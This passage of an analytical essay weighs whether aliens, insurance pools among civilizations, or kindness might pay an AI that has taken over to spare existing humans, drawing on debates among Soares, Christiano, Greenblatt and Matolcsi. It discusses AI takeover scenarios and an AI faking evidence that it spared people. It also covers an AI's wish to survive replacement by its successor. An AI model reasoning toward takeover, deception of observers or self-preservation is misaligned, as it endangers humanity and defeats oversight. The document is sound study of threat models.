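One evaluator, Stijn Bruers, has only weak confidence that people reject the asymmetry, because he expects their answers to depend heavily on which populations they can choose between. The other evaluator, who is anonymous, doubts that choices between imaginary populations reveal settled moral views. In one study, fewer than half of the participants recognized that two populations contained the same total happiness. This confusion is a serious objection to precise conclusions about totals and averages, but a weaker one to the simple finding that people think adding a happy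 person is good.

The anonymous evaluator also objects to reporting an average as what "people believe", since it may match nobody's view. The average is also the wrong figure for predicting a sale. American scores for the copy of Kennedy's sweater averaged 29 with a standard deviation of 31, so some participants must have thought it nearly worthless and others nearly as good as the original. People in a surviving civilization would vary in the same way, and the seller needs only a few who are rich enough and would accept no copy.

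## Whether slight concern for humans would settle for improved ones

The people in these experiments chose between an original and a copy that was at best equally good. A very capable buyer could also make something it liked better than the original.

Writers on AI risk have argued at length about whether an AI that took over would spare humans if it cared about them slightly. Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expect such an AI to replace people with something it preferred. Christiano and Greenblatt think it might well leave them alone. Most of the arguments concern what any very capable agent would do with a weak preference, so they also apply to a buyer, though not always as strongly.

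### Artificial horses

After cars became common, the horse population fell by more than 80% from its peak around 1910. Soares and Yudkowsky argue that the fall would have been even steeper if people could have bought artificial horses that looked much like real ones but were cheaper to own, more fun to ride and more loving. They make this argument in *But we still have horses. Why wouldn't AI keep us around?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

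Some of the remaining horses were still useful. Owners kept others because they loved horses and cared about their own in particular. If artificial horses existed, people who love horses in general might well switch to them, but people attached to a particular horse would keep it.

In the earlier model, the rider values the substitute more than the original, so the identity premium is negative. Suppose a buyer values the existing humans at 100 and improved humans at 120, and can make the improved ones for 5. If it wants only one population, its price ceiling for the existing humans is 5 − 20 = −15, so the seller would have to pay it at least 15 to take them. A buyer who always wants more would still pay up to 5 × 100/120, or about 4.2, because it has a use for any population it can get cheaply enough. This second buyer has the higher ceiling here, which never happened when substitutes were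 no better than the originals.

Soares makes a similar argument about nature in the comments under *But why would the AI kill us?* He considers it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something roughly like humans. But people who decided to preserve the environment might also change it deeply, to end the suffering of wild animals or to suit their own tastes. An AI that treated humanity this way would end up with what Soares calls an "optimized facsimile", and he counts that outcome as killing everyone.

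In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, also on the book's website, Soares and Yudkowsky explain that they expect such changes because an agent's preferences interact, so its other preferences would distort a weak one. Even keen conservationists might remove the mosquitoes that kill children, or want larvae that eat living flesh to anesthetize their victims first. By the same reasoning, a buyer that liked humans and hated conflict would prefer humans who never argued.

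The improved humans would be better only by the buyer's standards. Soares and Yudkowsky imagine an AI that has every human value except a liking for novelty, and so repeats the same best day forever. A buyer like this would consider its substitutes superb, and would decide what to pay for existing humans on that basis.

The argument depends on the buyer having many options. A commenter under Soares's essay points out that caring about "something about humans" might lead an agent of modest abilities to keep people alive and well, but would no longer do so if the agent could satisfy that preference far more precisely. Another, under *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, thinks a cheap fake might be enough, just as a plush toy can satisfy a wish for a pet. The children who refused to exchange their security blankets are a counterexample, since some wishes are for a particular object.

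Curiosity seems easier to satisfy with something other than people. Soares and Yudkowsky argue in *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?* that, for almost any set of values, the most fascinating minds to study would not be human. Yet they also describe aliens who buy a copy of an AI's record of Earth and run digital humans for their own purposes, and they call this the most plausible story they know in which humanity lives on after such an AI. They say only that the aliens might have one reason or another, so it is unclear why the aliens would want humans if better minds are available for nearly every purpose. An interest in history would explain the purchase, because an improved human would be poor evidence of what had evolved on Earth.

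### A hundred dollars a year

Christiano begins his reply to Soares by noting that a trillionth of humanity's resources is only about $100 a year. Most societies would spend much more than that on many minor goals, such as protecting the environment, treating fictional characters well, or respecting gods they are fairly sure do not exist. Christiano expects messy processes to produce minds with messy preferences, and he sees many ways such a mind could come to care a little about the civilization that created it.

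Yudkowsky (2024) criticizes a cruder version of this argument in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*. An AI that left Earth its sunlight would give up about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's output. The same fraction of businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is about $77, and Arnault will not send a stranger $77 just because he can afford it. Even if he spent his fortune on random things at $77 each, he could buy fewer than three billion of them, and there are far more possible things than that.

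This is a good answer to anyone who thinks Earth is safe because the solar system is large, but not to Christiano, who argues that a slight wish to spare people is likely and would be enough. Yudkowsky accepts that Arnault could spend $77 on a cookie if he wanted to. But even if Arnault would gain more than $77 from eating the cookie, a seller could count on getting that price only if Arnault couldn't buy one for less elsewhere. A seller of humans has the same problem with any buyer who would be happy with substitutes.

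In the podcast interview *Transcript: Yudkowsky on Bankless follow-up Q&A*, Yudkowsky agrees that an AI would need to care about people only a tiny bit to spare them. But he thinks getting it to care a tiny bit is basically the same problem as getting it to care completely. Similarly, if a computer ran Windows 11 for a tiny fraction of the time and an old operating system for the rest, someone would still have to write all of Windows 11.

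A preference can be about humans and still be wrong in its details. Soares and Yudkowsky list several ways an AI might interpret a preference for free people to get what they want. It might grant every wish until somebody wished for humanity's destruction, or hold people to the values of the 2020s forever. It might count nearly all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous of them.

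The argument about Windows is weaker when applied to buyers, because nobody on Earth has to write their values. A human civilization that survived elsewhere would already have human values. There may also be many buyers. A commenter on Soares's essay asked why aliens should be more likely than the AI to want humans in a zoo, and suggested it's because there are more aliens. If one agent in a thousand cares about people in the right way, the chance that a single AI does is 0.1%, but the chance that at least one of 5,000 civilizations does is over 99%.

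This calculation assumes that the civilizations' values are independent of each other. If careful thought led every advanced mind to give up its concern for existing people, having 5,000 civilizations would not help. A civilization that did care would also need to be rich enough to pay and able to trade with the seller.

### Liking cows and respecting what they want

In a separate exchange with Soares, Christiano described a kind of concern that improved humans could not satisfy. People have tastes about cows that a well-designed, cow-shaped object might satisfy better than a real cow. But people also care a little about whether the actual cows get what they want. Someone who cares in this way tries to work out what the cows would prefer, and avoids treating them in ways they would find perverse if they understood. Christiano calls this kindness, for want of a better word.

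A substitute can satisfy a buyer who likes cows, but it cannot give an existing cow what that cow wants. Before the substitute exists, it has no wishes that the buyer could respect by making it. Kindness in this sense resembles the person-affecting views discussed earlier, although a buyer could have it without holding any ethical theory.

A buyer might have both attitudes. Suppose it gets 90 units of value from having one population of humans to its taste and another 10 from the existing humans getting what they want, so it values the existing humans at 100. For 5, it can make improved humans, who suit its taste better and are worth 110 to it. If it could have only one population, the most it would pay for the existing humans would be 5 + 100 − 110, or −5, so it would choose the improved ones. But it can have both. The improved humans satisfy only its taste, so after making them for a net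 gain of 105, it would still pay up to 10 for the existing humans to live as they wish.

Soares doubts that people are kind in Christiano's sense. He might spend $5 to give all fish what they want, but not if the same $5 could satisfy them in a way that eventually made them wiser and taught them the meaning of friendship. He guesses that humans who met a young alien species would teach it about friendship instead of simply granting its wishes. Christiano replies that if the creatures really disliked the proposed help, most people would look for another way to help. Soares is more worried about creatures who endorse every step and end up somewhere they would never have chosen at the start.

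This is a serious worry for the people being sold, but it hardly reduces the demand for them. In Soares's example, the fish are still the original fish. A buyer who wanted to educate the existing humans could not use substitutes, so it would have to deal with the seller just as a buyer who wanted to leave them alone would.

Oliver Habryka, who also replied to Christiano, raises an objection that implies less demand. He thinks that after long reflection he might see no reason to give special consideration to the beings who happened to be alive in 2022. He compares this with how people stopped making sacrifices to sky gods because they came to think about the world in terms that left no place for gods, not because they became less generous. In the same way, "existing", "weak" and "preference" might turn out to be confused ideas. Christiano does not believe that thinking for longer would make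 humans lose 99% of their kindness.

Neither of them can show what a civilization would value after a million years of thought. But Habryka also expects that reflection to be chaotic, with even different humans reaching different conclusions. If so, some of the 5,000 civilizations would probably still care about existing people. Habryka's objection would rule out every buyer only if reflection led all of them to stop caring about existing people.

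Other writers expect respect for existing beings to be common. One commenter under Soares's essay suggests that AIs trained on human culture are likely to respect the boundaries of any being that matters morally. They would then leave existing humans alone, although this respect would give them no reason to create humans if there were none. They would treat octopus people the same way. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* similarly argues that things can persist because they already exist, even if they are not the best possible things to create.

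This directly answers the argument about artificial horses, but it helps an AI's captives more than it helps the seller. A distant buyer can respect people's boundaries without paying anything, as with the duty of respect that Bader considered. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* also describes an attitude that is more useful to the seller. Humans would probably not want to let an existing octopus civilization go extinct if saving it took trivial resources and was completely safe. A buyer with this attitude would pay, as long as the price was trivial.

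Even then, it matters whether the concern is for a civilization or for its members. In a scenario from a reply under the same essay, a very stingy superintelligence lets everyone die and later restarts humanity from genetic data and Internet archives. Humanity would have a future without anyone now alive. A buyer who wanted only to save humanity from extinction might accept this, and would then not need the seller's living people.

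### Peaches, apples and a spare galaxy

The dispute so far concerns what a slight preference is for, while the exchange about fruit under Greenblatt's essay concerns how an agent acts on one. The commenter, who would buy only peaches if each peach were worth $5 to them and each apple five cents, objected to inferring that an agent who cares slightly about something will spend a small share of its resources on it. Even a moderate taste for variety would not necessarily justify that inference, since a shopper whose tenth-favorite fruit is apples might be satisfied with their five favorites.

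Another commenter estimated how much computing the AI would give up by using matter to support humans. If an 80-kilogram person needs 100 times their weight in supporting material, the AI could use that material to perform about 10³⁹ operations per second. All existing computers would need around three billion years to perform as many operations as the AI could in one second. The commenter concluded that no AI with only a slight preference would keep people in their bodies.

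Greenblatt replies that he is not assuming any taste for variety. He says the fruit shopper has only a slight preference, whereas an AI that cares slightly, in his sense, actually gives up a little for people when it faces a choice. He concedes that an agent that values only the final arrangement of matter would have no reason to favor existing people, who were only using the matter first, and would also kill aliens to use their matter for something better. But humans often care about more than the final arrangement. Greenblatt thinks that even fairly utilitarian people would probably not kill everyone on Earth to gain a galaxy.

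This answers the charge that he made a mistake in reasoning, but partly by definition, since an agent that cares enough to pay will pay. The question is then how many agents care that much. Greenblatt distinguishes agents who would give a billionth of their resources even after learning that they were extremely rich from agents who would give only a fixed amount, which becomes a smaller fraction of their resources as they get richer.

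A civilization that gives a fixed share of its resources to save people could eventually give far more than one that values them at a fixed amount. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* puts the number of reachable galaxies at about four billion. A civilization that owned a thousand galaxies of 100 billion stars each, and gave a billionth of its resources to save people, would give 100,000 stars. If it later owned four billion galaxies, it would give four galaxies, or 400 billion stars. A civilization that valued the same people at a fixed 100,000 stars would still give only 100,000. The month's delay described earlier might cost the seller about 25 billion stars, so only the first civilization could offer enough to save the people.

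Critics doubt that a very capable mind would naturally set aside a fixed share of its resources. One commenter thinks that some humans do this, as do groups that divide a budget among factions, but that it fits badly with typical agents trained by reinforcement learning, which learn by trial and error from rewards. Another calls it a human failure to respond to the size of the stakes, and says that failing this way in general would badly damage a superintelligence's abilities. The second objection seems too strong, because an agent could know exactly how large a galaxy was, and plan well, while still choosing to reserve part of its resources for a particular purpose.

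A third commenter describes two other ways an AI could care about humans and still not spend resources on saving them. It might want to give a tiny share of its resources to humans and an equal share to each of a vast number of other causes, which together would take too much. Or it might decide how to use each solar system in turn, and find each time that saving people was a good use but not the best one. Greenblatt tentatively gives a 35% chance that AIs would care enough for people's own sake to spend more than one part in ten billion of their resources on keeping them alive. This is less than half the chance he gives to sufficient payment from outside, on the conditions described earlier.

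### Preferences that would survive

A buyer who sets aside a fixed share behaves differently from both buyers in the earlier model. Its ceiling does not fall as it gets better at making good lives, because it has already decided not to spend that share on them. But reserving a share answers only the objection about peaches. If the buyer reserved the share for human-like company, it would still spend it on artificial substitutes for humans. The table combines the two questions, assuming the buyer can make improved humans.

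| What the buyer wants | How it spends its resources | The most it would pay for existing humans |
|---|---|---|
| Beings like humans | On the best use of each unit | Less than improved humans would cost |
| Beings like humans | Reserves a fixed share for them | Less than improved humans would cost |
| Existing people to get what they want | On the best use of each unit | Very little, unless it cares about them a great deal |
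| Existing people to get what they want | Reserves a fixed share for them | The whole share |
| To avoid harming existing people | On anything that harms nobody | Nothing |

A slight preference therefore creates substantial demand only if it is for the people who already exist and the buyer sets aside part of its budget for them, whatever else it wants. If the buyer doesn't set money aside, the preference would have to be strong, like Matolcsi's wish to save his friends. Meeting both conditions is quite demanding but not outlandish, since many people give a small part of their income to a cause without first checking whether they would enjoy spending it on something else more.

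Greenblatt's best example is less useful for predicting what buyers would do than what an AI would do. Refusing to kill everyone on Earth for a galaxy is different from giving up a galaxy to stop someone else from killing them. Many people who would never harm a stranger for money spend very little on saving strangers. Christiano's examples are better evidence about buyers because they include things that societies pay for, but hardly any of those involve rescuing someone from a third party who demands payment.

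Rich people sometimes pay for originals when a replica would be easy to make. A commenter under *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* mentions that Jeff Bezos raised the Apollo 11 rocket engines from the ocean floor and gave them to the Smithsonian. The commenter argues that the beneficiaries of such generosity do not get to choose its form. A buyer who valued humanity as Bezos valued the engines might pay well for existing humans rather than substitutes, and then keep their brain scans in storage.

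## Civilizations that pay so that they would be saved in turn

A buyer could also pay for existing humans without particularly caring about them. Suppose many civilizations build powerful AIs without knowing whether they will keep control of them. Each wants its people to live even if it loses control. They could all adopt a policy under which those that keep control pay the AIs that defeated the others to spare the defeated people. This is mutual insurance, and civilizations that never meet would have to arrange it by acausal trade.

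A civilization that joined the scheme to save its own people gets nothing if the survivors let those people die and create equally happy strangers, even if the survivors would like the strangers just as much. Home insurance is different, because a homeowner whose house burns down will usually accept a new house or a check. The survivors pay extra to save the original people because the insured civilization cared which people were saved, and the survivors had hoped that somebody would do the same for them.

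### What Matolcsi would pay for

In the comments under *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Matolcsi came to describe his plan, which rewards simulated AIs for sparing their people, as a form of insurance. Young civilizations do not know how likely they are to succeed or how large their universe is compared with others. Those that succeed and turn out to live in a large universe rescue the rest.

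Matolcsi's offers of ten planets for leaving people alone and two for uploads, mentioned earlier, are part of a longer price list. He would deduct something for each person the AI killed while taking over, but would still pay two planets if some human population permanently survived in freedom. He would pay the two for uploads only if the AI found it necessary to kill everyone physically and his advisers assured him that the uploads had experiences like ours. He would pay ten more planets for improving Earth in ways that he would approve of and its inhabitants would not really mind.

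On this list, a few thousand free survivors are worth as much as uploads of all eight billion people. The two planets are payment for humanity continuing, and the other eight are payment for particular living people. The AI gets nothing for new humans it makes after killing everyone.

The price for uploads could undercut the price for living people. Let *p* be the AI's probability that it is in one of the simulations. Leaving people on Earth gains it ten planets in a simulation and loses it one in reality. Uploading them gains it two in a simulation and costs almost nothing in reality. Leaving them alone is the better choice only if:

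10*p* − (1 − *p*) > 2*p*

This means *p* has to be above one in nine. An AI that put *p* at 10% would spare Earth if the only alternative were to kill everyone for no reward, because the threshold for that choice is one in eleven. But it would upload everyone if it could collect two planets for the uploads. Matolcsi's condition that the killing be necessary prevents this, as long as the AI expects the simulators to check.

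Matolcsi would ask for more from an AI that wanted only to survive. To guarantee its survival, it would have to hand power to a new AI that shared humanity's aims. If it merely spared people, it would have a 50% chance of survival, and if it harmed them unnecessarily, at most 25%. Greenblatt objected that other civilizations could make the same AI similar offers, so humanity would have to offer more. Matolcsi agreed that this part of the plan was unlikely to work.

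Another commenter, Lucius Bushnaq, noted that an AI that had won could also run simulations, to reassure its younger self that it could safely ignore humanity's offer. If AIs win in most branches, they could run far more simulations than humans could. Matolcsi replied that running simulations takes few resources and that most of the resources would go to rewarding the AIs inside them. Some humans would give much more than one planet to save Earth, but an AI that values all planets equally would never give up two planets to gain one. Attachment to these particular people weakens a buyer's position when negotiating with a seller, but it greatly helps the buyer outbid anyone without it.

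The deal serves Matolcsi's common-sense wish to save his friends, but a total utilitarian would still reject it. Although Matolcsi has become more sympathetic to total utilitarianism, he thinks common sense holds far more than a hundred-millionth of the seats in his moral parliament, which is enough to fund the scheme.

One commenter posed a dilemma for Matolcsi. If he wants at least one Earth society to continue, one will anyway in the branches where humanity succeeds. If he wants as many as possible, he should create new ones and not stop at rescuing one for each AI. Matolcsi conceded that his view was probably incoherent. He may have conceded too much, because the dilemma covers only wishes about the number of societies and leaves out the wish for a friend to live.

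### Whether the survivors would keep their promise

The survivors would have to pay after the danger had passed. Matolcsi now fears for everyone he loves, so giving up a small fraction of the universe to save them seems obviously worthwhile. A million years after a success, he and his friends would be safe, and he might see the payment only as ten good planets going to waste. He therefore wanted to commit in advance, which he described as his current self yelling at his future self.

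Wei Dai, who proposed one of the decision theories used in this debate, doubted that promising now to pay later would have any force. In the comments under *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Dai compares such a promise to a child's vow to spend any future fortune on comic books and action figures, a vow the adult would ignore. Nothing people can do today would bind their later selves, so nobody knows whether they would pay.

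Matolcsi answered that a solemn promise to spend one part in a hundred million of a fortune on action figures would usually work. Dai was not convinced, arguing that people can spare small sums today partly because they run out of good ways to spend money. Future utilitarians would not, so giving up even a tiny fraction would be a much bigger sacrifice for them. The two buyers in the earlier model differ in the same way, which suggests that a buyer of the first kind might make a promise and turn into the second kind before it fell due.

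Dai is right that the promise binds nobody, but the AI does not need to be certain of payment. Another commenter suggested that a young AI would put the chance of payment at about 50%. A ten-planet reward would then have an expected value of five planets, which is still more than the one planet at stake if there are at least as many simulations as real takeovers. But the 50% estimate is based more on ignorance than on evidence, and a lower estimate would require larger rewards.

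Some of the people deciding might also remember the danger. Matolcsi expects humanity's descendants to care a lot about the people of 2024 because some of them will have lived through that time and feared that an AI would kill their families. After others warned that acausal trade could expose people to blackmail, he made a weaker promise. He said that if humanity succeeds and he lives to see it, he will remember how frightening this period was and, unless a serious new objection turns up, will spend a significant fraction of his own resources on the scheme if necessary.

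Insurance may give survivors another reason to pay. In a puzzle called counterfactual mugging, someone who can reliably predict what you will do tosses a coin. If it lands tails, they ask you for a small sum. If it lands heads, they give you a large sum, but only if they predict that you would have paid on tails. Suppose it lands tails. Paying now can only lose you money, yet people who are disposed to pay do better on average. Updateless decision theory, which Dai proposed, recommends paying because it chooses the policy that looked best before the toss. A civilization that has just learned it is safe is in a similar position, since it would have wanted others to pay if it had turned out not to be safe.

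This would give even a selfish survivor a reason to rescue strangers. But it persuades only those who accept the theory, and Dai no longer fully endorses it. He says that if his future self follows something like it, that will be because it seems right at the time, not because of an earlier commitment.

### Seventy-five coin flips

The most natural rescuers would be people in other branches who have the same friends as the people in danger, but Soares thinks they would be too poor to help. In the many-worlds interpretation, branches have different weights. A quantum event with even odds divides a branch into two, each with half the weight. If humanity's survival required 75 such events to go differently, the surviving branches have about one part in 2⁷⁵, or 4 × 10²², of the weight of the failed ones. An AI that cares about each branch in proportion to its weight would discount the survivors'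 offers by that factor. On the figures used earlier, of four billion reachable galaxies with 100 billion stars each, the survivors have about 4 × 10²⁰ stars to offer. Even if they offered all of them, the AI would value the offer at less than one star in its own branch.

Soares chose 75 because it is roughly the point at which a star becomes unaffordable, not as an estimate of humanity's chances. He also warns against confusing someone's confidence that humanity will survive with the share of branches in which it does. Someone who gives humanity a 50% chance might think that it survives in nearly all branches or fails in nearly all of them, without knowing which.

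In Soares's view, people in branches that split from ours very recently would care most about their other selves here, but almost all of them would be dead too. Branches that split off generations ago might have been luckier, but they would contain different people, who would have a huge number of failed branches to worry about besides ours.

Matolcsi and Greenblatt replied that history is more sensitive to chance than this. Their best argument uses Soares's own career. Greenblatt supposes that Soares is 35, and that the risk of takeover would be one in ten billion higher if he had never been born. A single quantum coin flip 35 years ago could have determined whether someone like him was born, and so changed the risk by about one in ten billion, far more than one in 2⁷⁵. For a split ten years ago, Greenblatt similarly estimates that perhaps ten coin flips would change the weather or the spread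 of an illness enough to give Soares one more week of work. One week out of a 20-year career would reduce the risk by about one in ten trillion.

The argument challenges anyone who works on AI safety but thinks the outcome is almost completely fixed, though Greenblatt admits the argument is only roughly right. It doesn't show that nearby branches could pay much. If only one branch in ten billion survives, the survivors could offer each failed branch at most a ten-billionth of a universe, even if they kept nothing for themselves. That might not cover the cost of keeping people's bodies alive. Greenblatt agrees that such a low survival rate would make trade difficult.

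Soares then accepted that 75 coin flips would very likely be enough if they happened 50 years ago, since that is enough time for different people to be born. The figure was meant for people who have already heard the AI's factories coming. He still guessed that saving humanity would take more than 75 flips starting from the present day, if Earth is as doomed as it looks to him.

The branches with money to spend may therefore have few of our friends in them. Greenblatt notes that people over 50 would exist on both sides of a split 35 years ago, and thinks they would care about their other selves and their children perhaps a tenth as much as usual, or more. But most people born since the split would exist on only one side, so the other side's versions of their friends would never have known them.

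### Three planets

Insurance can give civilizations a reason to save strangers. In Greenblatt's simplest example, one universe has three inhabited planets, each with a 50% chance of losing control to its AI. The aliens on each planet would spend as much as a thousandth of their future resources to avoid dying. If the three outcomes are independent and any planet that keeps control pays to save the others, everyone lives unless all three lose control. Each planet's chance of dying then falls from 50% to 12.5%.

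Soares restated the argument with much less favorable numbers. If each surviving civilization spends a millionth of its resources on rescues, but only one civilization in a thousand survives, the survivors can offer about a billionth of a universe for each failed civilization. If the AI wants a thousand times the resources the rescue uses, because of the distance, the effort of arranging the deal and competing offers, only a trillionth of a universe is left to spend on the people.

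More generally, let *s* be the share of members that survive, *f* the share of its resources that each survivor pays, and *k* the factor lost to these costs. Each failed member receives:

*f* × *s*/(1 − *s*) ÷ *k*

In the table, *k* is always 1,000. The first row is Soares's example, and the others change one number at a time.

| Members that survive | What each survivor pays | What reaches each failed member |
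|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | A millionth | A trillionth |
| 3 in 10 | A millionth | 430 trillionths |
| 1 in 1,000 | A thousandth | A billionth |

By Greenblatt's estimates of what it would cost to keep existing humans, the trillionth in Soares's example might pay only for uploads. That would satisfy a member who accepted Parfit's account of survival but not one who insisted on bodily continuity. Keeping living people would require either many more surviving civilizations or a much larger contribution, such as the thousandth that the aliens on the three planets would pay.

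### Who would want humanity in the pool

Soares's main objection to the scheme is that failures would tend to happen together. If the three planets all succeed or all fail, each still has a 50% chance of dying, because when they fail nobody is left to pay. Much of Soares's expectation that humanity will die comes from cases where the problem is far too hard for any civilization like ours. In those cases, a pool of such civilizations would have very few survivors, whatever they had agreed.

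Greenblatt answers that the pool needs very few survivors. He thinks more than one comparable civilization in a thousand should keep control even in the worst tenth of the cases Soares has in mind. His own guess is a 35% chance of takeover, with about 30% of comparable civilizations avoiding it even in the worst tenth of cases. An ordinary insurer can go bankrupt if a tenth of a city's houses burn down in one night, but a single surviving civilization might cover 999 claims with a millionth of its wealth. Failures would therefore have to be almost perfectly correlated to ruin the scheme.

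Soares also doubts that competent civilizations would want to insure humanity. He compares humanity to a lifelong smoker who already has a large throat tumor. People might give the smoker money out of charity, but they wouldn't form a cancer insurance pool with him. Greenblatt replies that the smoker could have joined at the age of ten. He imagines a society of selfish people who each have a one-in-ten chance of becoming fabulously rich. At age ten, many would promise a millionth of any future fortune in return for good health care if they stayed poor. Likewise, he argues, civilizations that each put their own risk of doom at 50% would want to make the deal before thinking further, even if more thought would make each of them nearly certain whether it was doomed.

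Soares doubts that such a deal would work, because a civilization competent enough to survive could probably work out that it was competent before it promised anything, and would then have no reason to promise. James Faville, another commenter, points out that the AI a successful civilization had built would be the one paying, rather than a young civilization like ours. Such an AI could set aside what it knew about how hard the problem had been, just as someone can agree to bet on a distant digit of pi without looking it up. If humanity failed to control its AI and was not saved by something that took fewer resources, Faville guesses there is a 30% chance that some kind of insurance would let it survive to a substantial extent.

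The survivors might also find better ways to protect themselves. Soares accepts that a civilization might look for points where its own history could have gone wrong, and pay the AIs in those branches to spare its people. If it once contained a small group of rebels who might have launched an AI too early, it could work out what that AI would have wanted and make it an offer. Soares expects civilizations to find so many such opportunities that they would spend their whole insurance budget before they got to humanity. They could also try to recreate dead civilizations themselves, without involving the AIs.

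This seems the most damaging of his objections, because it does not depend on how many civilizations survive. A survivor's near misses involve its own people, or people very like them, and whatever it spends on strangers it cannot spend on them. Greenblatt replies that nobody has to settle the details now. He argues that survival takes so few resources that, if people care enough about it, some scheme should work, and finding one is enough. But this shows only that there would be a large gain to share, not that humanity would receive any of it.

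Soares guesses that one large universe is worth more than two small ones, which is another reason for survivors not to pay. Greenblatt bases his answer on what people are likely to do, whether or not they should. He admits that it is "kind of crazy" to care so much about not dying when the same galaxies could hold more happy simulated lives. Habryka, commenting under *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, is unsure whether he should prefer saving humanity elsewhere to recreating Earth as a reserve in his own universe, which seems much easier.

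Both remarks are reasons not to join, and a civilization that would be content with new happy lives would gain little from the insurance. The scheme would therefore attract the civilizations that care most about their own people. This helps, because those members would never accept substitutes as a payout, but it also means the pool might be small.

### Contract or kindness

Matolcsi thinks that if humans decide to pay, that is evidence that others would too, so humans would be partly responsible for their own rescue. Soares compares this to a child who sees a firefighter pull a woman from a burning building and says they would do the same if they were big and strong. The child deserves very little credit. Matolcsi agrees that the comparison fits if the rescuers are a civilization that diverged from ours long ago, but thinks it fails if they are genetic copies of people now alive.

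Soares has a good test for telling kindness from insurance. People who say they would buy aliens from the AIs that defeated them, and give the aliens a nice life, rarely add that they would do so only for aliens who would have done the same for humans, so they are describing kindness. An insurance scheme would need that condition, because if civilizations were saved whether or not they paid, none would have a reason to join.

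The condition also affects whether a buyer would accept substitutes. A kind buyer might be happy to create new aliens if saving the old ones were too expensive. An insurer, however, looks for a civilization that died, checks that it would have paid if it had survived, and then pays that civilization's AI to save its people. If the AI killed them and made a more generous population, the new people might well have joined the pool, but they would never have faced the risk from their own AI that the pool covers.

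While working out the terms of a bet with Matolcsi, Soares withdrew his argument that survivors would lack the information to find the right AIs. He now accepts that the share of aliens acting under something like a contract is not vanishingly small. But he thinks the simulations are an unnecessary complication. The simulators could approach an AI openly, buy its creators for one star and give the creators another, instead of hiding from the AI and giving it two stars if it gave one to its creators. He therefore prefers to think of the arrangement as a sale to nearby aliens, some of whom would want humans for reasons that humans would not like.

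He also questions whether aliens in the pool would deliver what the insured had wanted. For example, they might give each person freedom and a budget of wishes in a way that many people would not survive. Greenblatt agrees that kindness is more likely than insurance to pay for human survival. If kind buyers do not already provide most of the money that would be useful, he estimates a 35% chance that insurance matters on his own view of the danger and a 20% chance on Soares's. These are guesses, but they differ by less than a factor of two even after a long argument.

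### Rewards for sparing one's creators

An alien could encourage AIs to spare people without joining a pool or buying anyone, by treating AIs better if they had treated their creators well. Miller and avturchin (2025), in *Warning Aliens About the Dangerous AI We Might Create*, propose that humanity broadcast a message asking other civilizations to follow this rule and promising to apply it to the AIs they create. The main purpose of the message is to warn aliens not to run any program that arrives from Earth, in case a hostile AI sent it.

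One commenter asked how much energy it would take to make such a signal detectable in every direction. Miller and avturchin suggest aiming at groups of stars instead, including some in the Andromeda galaxy. The energy required may not matter much, because they mainly want to influence the AI on Earth. It would probably read the message during its training, and it could not be sure that nobody had received it. Andromeda is about 2.5 million light-years away, so the AI would have to wait about five million years before it could infer anything from the lack of a reply.

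Turchin had earlier described a "great universal deal" among all intelligent beings, including humans, AIs, aliens and the owners of simulations. They would all preserve the lives and values of the earlier generations that created AIs. The essay about an AI's reputation, mentioned above, gives a more self-interested reason to follow such a rule, since aliens might be more willing to cooperate with an AI that had spared its makers.

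An AI could not earn this reward by making new humans if the aliens applied the rule strictly. If it killed its creators and then made eight billion happier people, it would still have treated its creators terribly. The new people would be evidence that it could be kind to someone, but they did not make the AI, and it never had to tolerate them before it had full control. If the aliens paid for them anyway, the AI would have less incentive to spare anyone, for the same reason that Matolcsi's two planets for uploads could weaken that incentive.

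The creators' descendants are a harder case, since they may be the only people left when aliens arrive. They did not build the AI, but their existence would be good evidence that it had let their ancestors live. The aliens would be rewarding the AI for its past conduct, so it could earn the reward even if people had lived long, free lives and then chosen to have no more children.

This also means the reward may not protect most of humanity. Only a tiny fraction of the world's eight billion people work on AI. If an alien counted only those people as the creators, the AI could earn the reward by sparing them and killing everyone else. The rule doesn't require the alien to count the whole civilization, though that seems more sensible, since the engineers relied on other people's food, schools and writing.

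The AI might also cheat. In the essay about reputation, a friend asks what would happen if the AI altered people's brains so that they always smiled for the cameras. If aliens could not tell the difference, the AI would use fewer resources by killing everyone and faking the evidence, and substitutes would be very convincing fakes. Aliens who expected this might stop offering the reward.

In Turchin's version, the AI has a personal interest in the rule because its partners include future versions of the AI. An AI that builds a more capable successor might want the successor to keep it running and not replace it with something better. As a creator itself, it would then have the same reason as humans to want a rule that protects originals. An AI that cared only about paperclips would not mind being replaced by a successor that made more of them, so this argument could persuade only an AI that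 wanted to survive for its own sake.

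## Making humans without the seller

In his argument with Greenblatt about insurance, Soares asked why a distant civilization that wanted to help the dead would pay the AI that killed them. The distant civilization could "cut out the middleman" and revive a randomly chosen dead civilization on its own computers. To pay the AI, it would have to work out what that particular AI wants, and Soares saw no reason to assume that this was much easier than working out what the dead had been like.

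Habryka considered the possibility that buyers would recreate Earth at home instead of paying for existing humans. In the comments under *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, he adds that anyone able to build simulations good enough to fool a young superintelligence could simulate Earths for their own sake.

Whether a random revival would be enough depends on what the buyer wants. A buyer that pities the victims of AI takeovers in general, but can help only some of them, has no reason to prefer one dead civilization to another, so a random choice would suit it. Someone who wants Matolcsi's friends back will almost certainly get strangers. Even if the revival happened to produce minds that matched the friends, this buyer would be satisfied only if it counted a mind that merely matches a person as that person, and all three accounts of identity discussed earlier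 deny that it is.

### Designed minds and evolved ones

A buyer who wants only flourishing, human-like lives can design them. The minds don't have to match anyone who ever lived, so the buyer needs no information about Earth, only an idea of what it likes. Aliens who wanted actual humans would need much more information. The human genome has about three billion letters, each with four possible values, so it holds roughly six billion bits. That fits on a memory stick, but no alien could guess it.

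Aliens could get something closer to a real civilization by letting one evolve. Matolcsi describes a way to do this as a fallback, in case computer simulations fail to fool an AI. His simulators would set aside physical planets, surround them with a shell of fake stars, and use tiny robots to watch as life evolved and eventually built an AI. He proposes the planets for testing AIs, but they would also supply a buyer with people who had their own languages, conflicts and family histories. Some buyers who would regard a designed mind as a toy might accept these people as real.

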